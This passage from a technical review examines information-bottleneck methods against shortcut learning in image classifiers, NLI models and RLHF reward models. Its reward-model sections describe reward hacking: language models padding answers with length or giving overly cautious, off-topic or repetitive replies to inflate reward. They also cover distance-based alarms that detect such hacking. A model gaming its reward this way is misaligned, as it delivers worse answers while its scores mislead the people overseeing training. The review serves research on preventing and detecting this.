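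On ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues compared the method only with cross-entropy training. For the smaller of two networks, error stayed at 25.1% on ordinary images but fell from 70.3% to 67.1% on renditions such as drawings and from 80.3% to 77.7% on sketches. Average corruption error fell by only 0.7 points.

They also pasted objects onto new backgrounds to test how much the models relied on the background. The method made the models better at recognising the pasted objects but barely reduced this reliance. The smaller network's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.5% with backgrounds from random classes, and from 86.3% to 88.3% with backgrounds from the object's own class. The difference between the two, which measures reliance on the background, shrank only from 8.5 to 7.8 points, and in the larger network from 7.3 to 7.1.

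### Lost cues and reversed cues

Redundant predictors are useful when new conditions destroy some of them. Blur may hide the texture of a camel's coat but leave the animal's outline visible, and a model that has learned both can still use the outline. Jeong and colleagues designed their method for this situation.

They can do harm when a cue remains visible but its relation to the label changes. In the earlier example with noisy labels, shape agrees with the recorded label 80% of the time and background agrees 90% of the time. A classifier that has both will do best in training by following the background whenever the two disagree. If backgrounds are random in a new country, that classifier will be right only half the time, while one that uses shape alone will still be right 80% of the time.

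This kind of change doesn't affect mutual information. A background that matches the label 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits about it, the same as one that matches 90% of the time. A representation can therefore keep all its label information in a new environment while the classifier trained on it gets most answers wrong.

Keeping both features at least makes repair easier. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe Deep Feature Reweighting, which assumes that a network has learned the stable feature and only gives it too little weight in the final layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that this is often largely true. The repair needs some data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and it cannot work if a bottleneck has removed the stable feature from the penultimate layer.

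## Language models and reward models

Information bottlenecks have helped language models in some of the same ways as they have helped image classifiers. They raised accuracy on new datasets when training data were scarce, and they made reward models, which score a language model's answers, harder to exploit. But few of these experiments show that compression removed a particular shortcut. In the reported result on text that differed from the training data, label smoothing did not help.

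### Clues in half of the input

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, placed a VIB layer between BERT, a pretrained language model, and the classifier. Their main test of shortcuts was natural language inference, in which the model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. For example, if the hypothesis writers tended to use "nobody" in contradictions, a model could use that word to predict the label without the premise. On the SNLI dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 62% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

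Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected VIB to remove superficial clues because, they suggest, a model needs many of them to match a few features of meaning, so meaning would be more compact to store. This contradicts the usual assumption that shortcuts are simpler, and they did not measure which is true.

They trained on 6,000 examples from SNLI or the similar MNLI dataset, and tested on 15 datasets. In both cases, VIB improved results on 13 of the 15. The average gain across all 15 was 5.5 points after training on SNLI and 3.8 after training on MNLI, compared with about one point for weight decay. However, they chose the settings using labelled development data from each target dataset, which wouldn't be available if the target were unknown.

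They also tested on "hard" subsets of examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. If VIB reduces reliance on the clues, the accuracy gap between the full test set and the hard subset should shrink. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models tested on the dataset they trained on, with ordinary fine-tuning first and VIB second. MNLI has two test sets.

| Dataset | Full test set | Hard subset | Gap |
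|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.5 → 81.8 | 65.7 → 68.4 | 14.8 → 13.5 |
| MNLI, first set | 72.7 → 74.7 | 59.7 → 61.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 |
| MNLI, second set | 72.4 → 73.1 | 60.6 → 61.0 | 11.9 → 12.0 |

The gap shrank slightly on SNLI and grew slightly on MNLI, so most of the improvement on hard examples seems to come from a better classifier overall.

A probe gave a more favourable result. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze each trained encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis alone. Its accuracy on SNLI was 53.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 36.7%, close to chance, with VIB. But the VIB probe was given noisy samples, while the VIB model uses the noise-free average at test time. As with Information Dropout, some of the clues may be readable once the noise is removed.

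The compression penalty also accounts for only part of VIB's gains on ordinary test data. On three small datasets, adding the extra layer without the penalty (β = 0) gave more than half of the improvement. The gains mostly disappeared with more data. On SNLI, VIB raised accuracy by 2.7 points with 200 training examples and by 0.4 with 6,000.

### How length becomes a shortcut

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual loss for a reward model r is

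−log σ( r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the two-class log-loss from earlier, with the difference in reward as the margin.

People tend to prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length. If length adds no information once quality is known, it is a redundant factor. It is also a shortcut, because length can stop indicating quality when the language model starts writing long answers with little content.

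Reinforcement learning makes this worse than an ordinary change in the data does, because it trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.5 for every hundred words. If two answers differ by 50 words, length shifts the comparison by only 0.25, which will rarely reverse it. But a language model that adds 1,000 words of padding gains 5. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and overoptimisation when the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

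Ranking accuracy may therefore miss the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that length can distort the size of rewards without changing the ranking. It also cites a finding that the implicit reward in DPO, which trains the language model directly on preferences, correlated weakly with length on the training data but substantially on answers written by the trained model.

### What InfoRM compresses

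In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a VIB layer to the reward model. The encoder is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer, and the decoder is a small network that outputs a reward. The loss includes a KL term for each of the two answers in a pair. A 128-dimensional bottleneck and β = 0.1 worked best in their tests.

InfoRM's stated aim is to penalise I(X;S|Y), as CEB does, where X is the answers, S the representation and Y the preference. Its loss uses the looser bound from VIB. The loss has no term for length, so InfoRM should drop length only if it is redundant. If annotators sometimes choose the longer answer regardless of quality, length helps predict their choices, and keeping it can lower the loss.

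Miao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores. With an ordinary reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. This is good evidence that InfoRM delays or prevents overoptimisation in this setting. But the wrong labels were random, so the experiment did not test what happens when annotators consistently prefer long answers.

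In experiments with human preference data, language models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. This evidence is indirect because anything that reduces overoptimisation would probably also reduce padding. A more direct test would be to score pairs of answers that differ only in length.

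### Results on larger models

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers was better. InfoRM clearly beat an ordinary reward model used alone. Developers usually add a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, so the table compares InfoRM without that penalty to an ordinary reward model with it. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons InfoRM won, then the percentage it lost. The last column adds IBL, a penalty described below.

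| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | Harmlessness prompts, with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM did much better on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, it lost more often than it won with two of the four models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these prompts, and they proposed IBL to address it.

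They also tested how often the reward models ranked pairs of answers correctly. On data like the training data, InfoRM's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the ordinary model's to 2.4 points above it. On four benchmarks from other sources, InfoRM was more accurate by 0.4 to 6.2 points, though the gains on one of them, RM-Bench, were only 0.4 to 1.2 points. So the bottleneck helped more on unfamiliar data, but the benefit varied widely.

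### Detecting overoptimisation

Both InfoRM papers use the compressed representation to detect reward hacking. In that representation, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked because they were overly cautious, off-topic or repetitive usually lay far from the answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were a much less reliable sign of hacking.

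The 2024 version of the alarm groups the new answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest old answer, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700. The 2025 version measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where s is the answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the old answers. This counts a deviation as larger if the old answers varied little in that direction. The alarm reports the share of answers so distant that fewer than 1% of old answers should be as far away, assuming a Gaussian distribution.

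IBL subtracts γ·D(s) from the reward, which discourages the language model from producing outliers. The alarm stayed low when Miao and colleagues used IBL, but IBL directly reduces the distance that the alarm measures, so this is weak evidence of success. The GPT-4 comparisons are more informative.

The alarm also suggests that the filtering has limits. If InfoRM had discarded everything about repetition and excessive caution, answers with only those faults would look normal in its representation. They stand out, so the representation must still respond to something about them, possibly their low quality or the irrelevant features themselves. Distance alone doesn't show which, and it can't separate hacked answers from unusually good ones.

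### Naming the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Their method penalises information about a named attribute b, such as which answer is longer:

I(predicted preference; answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b).

In practice, a second network is trained to predict b from the reward model's last hidden layer, while the reward model is trained to make that prediction difficult. Li and colleagues report that this training reduced biases towards length, flattery and formatting and improved the resulting language models.

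Removing all information about length would reduce accuracy, however. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. A perfect judge of quality would then choose the longer answer 70% of the time, and its choices would carry 0.12 bits about length. A judge whose choices carry no information about length must choose the longer answer exactly half the time, so it gets at least 20% of the pairs wrong. The weight λ has to balance this loss of accuracy against the length bias.

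The method also requires someone to know the bias in advance. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards others. Even known biases are hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the correlation between length and reward in recent reward models on the RewardBench2 benchmark. It was 0.37 in one model, and a correction based on a linear probe for length raised it to 0.44. In two others it was 0.27 and 0.30, and the correction made no significant difference. Some correlation is expected if longer answers are often better.

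*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method intended to reduce bias without naming the bias to be removed. It splits the representation into a compressed "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, while adversarial training removes anything that predicts preferences from the non-causal part. The method closely resembles the nuisance-extended bottleneck and has the same weakness. Length predicts preferences in training, so it may end up in the part that determines the reward. Yang and colleagues report lower sensitivity to length and flattery, so training may avoid this outcome, but the objective does not rule it out.

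### Label smoothing on text and preferences

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that label smoothing did not improve language models' generalisation to shifted data. This is broadly in line with the small effects on shifted images. Smoothing may still have changed which features the models used, because accuracy can stay the same while reliance on a shortcut changes.

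Smoothing can also apply to preference labels. The earlier approximation for equal margins gives a rough prediction of its effect, calculated here for a hypothetical example rather than measured in an experiment. Suppose the chosen answer is better by 1 unit of quality on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and longer by 50 words on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The ratio μ²/v is 4 for quality and 0.25 for length, so quality would provide about 94% of the average margin. But length would still have a positive weight, and a language model could exploit it by writing answers far longer than any in the training data.

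### When reasoning is the redundant feature

Compression can also favour the shortcut, because either the shortcut or the correct reasoning can be redundant given the other. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why language models trained only on whether their final answers are right can fail on slightly altered problems. Let S be a shortcut, C the reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and R the reward.

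1. In training, S predicts the reward so well that C adds nothing: I(R;C|S) = 0.
2. S takes far fewer examples to learn than C.
3. Training therefore favours a representation Z that depends only on S, so I(Z;C|S) = 0.

The equation in step 3 holds for any representation computed from S alone, so the argument depends on the two assumptions. The first is hard to satisfy, because the reasoning adds information whenever the shortcut has exceptions. Chen and colleagues allow for small deviations, but whether a network ignores a small advantage depends on how much data it is trained on, as in the description-length account.

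The second assumption is about how hard a feature is to learn, while a bottleneck penalizes the number of bits stored. Chen and colleagues describe the bottleneck objective as a conceptual stand-in for ordinary training's tendency to find simple solutions, and did not train a model with a bottleneck. Their assumption also conflicts with the one behind VIB fine-tuning, that meaning is more compact than superficial clues, though either could be true of a given dataset.

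They also prove that the error on new problems is at least (1 − η)·δ, where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works and δ is the lowest possible loss on the rest. More data of the same kind does not raise η. But they assume that the model uses only the shortcut, so the proof does not rule out that more data would make the model switch to reasoning.

Their experiment used 472 mathematics problems, in their original form and with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. They compared models rewarded for final answers with models rewarded for each step of the solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, first on the original problems and then on the changed ones.

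| Model | Reward for the final answer | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0 → 38.1 | 69.9 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 → 43.6 | 81.1 → 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4 → 22.0 | 47.8 → 36.8 |

Rewarding each step greatly reduced the drop. Chen and colleagues explain that a shortcut can produce a correct answer but not a valid series of steps. But the experiment doesn't test their first assumption, because the "shortcut" is the normal order of operations, which is the right method for the original problems and takes several reasoning steps to apply. The changed problems therefore test whether a model follows an unusual instruction instead of a familiar rule, which is a different skill from ignoring a superficial clue.

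Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes on problems in which familiar symbols had new meanings, such as "+" for multiplication. In models rewarded for final answers, the probes could identify the symbol from the first layer onwards but did little better than chance at identifying the operation it stood for. In models rewarded for each step, the probes could identify the operation in the deeper layers. Each probe result comes from a single run. The models rewarded for final answers still solved 22% to 44% of the changed problems, counting only answers that followed the new rule, so they must have encoded some information about the changed rules, even if a linear probe could not detect it.
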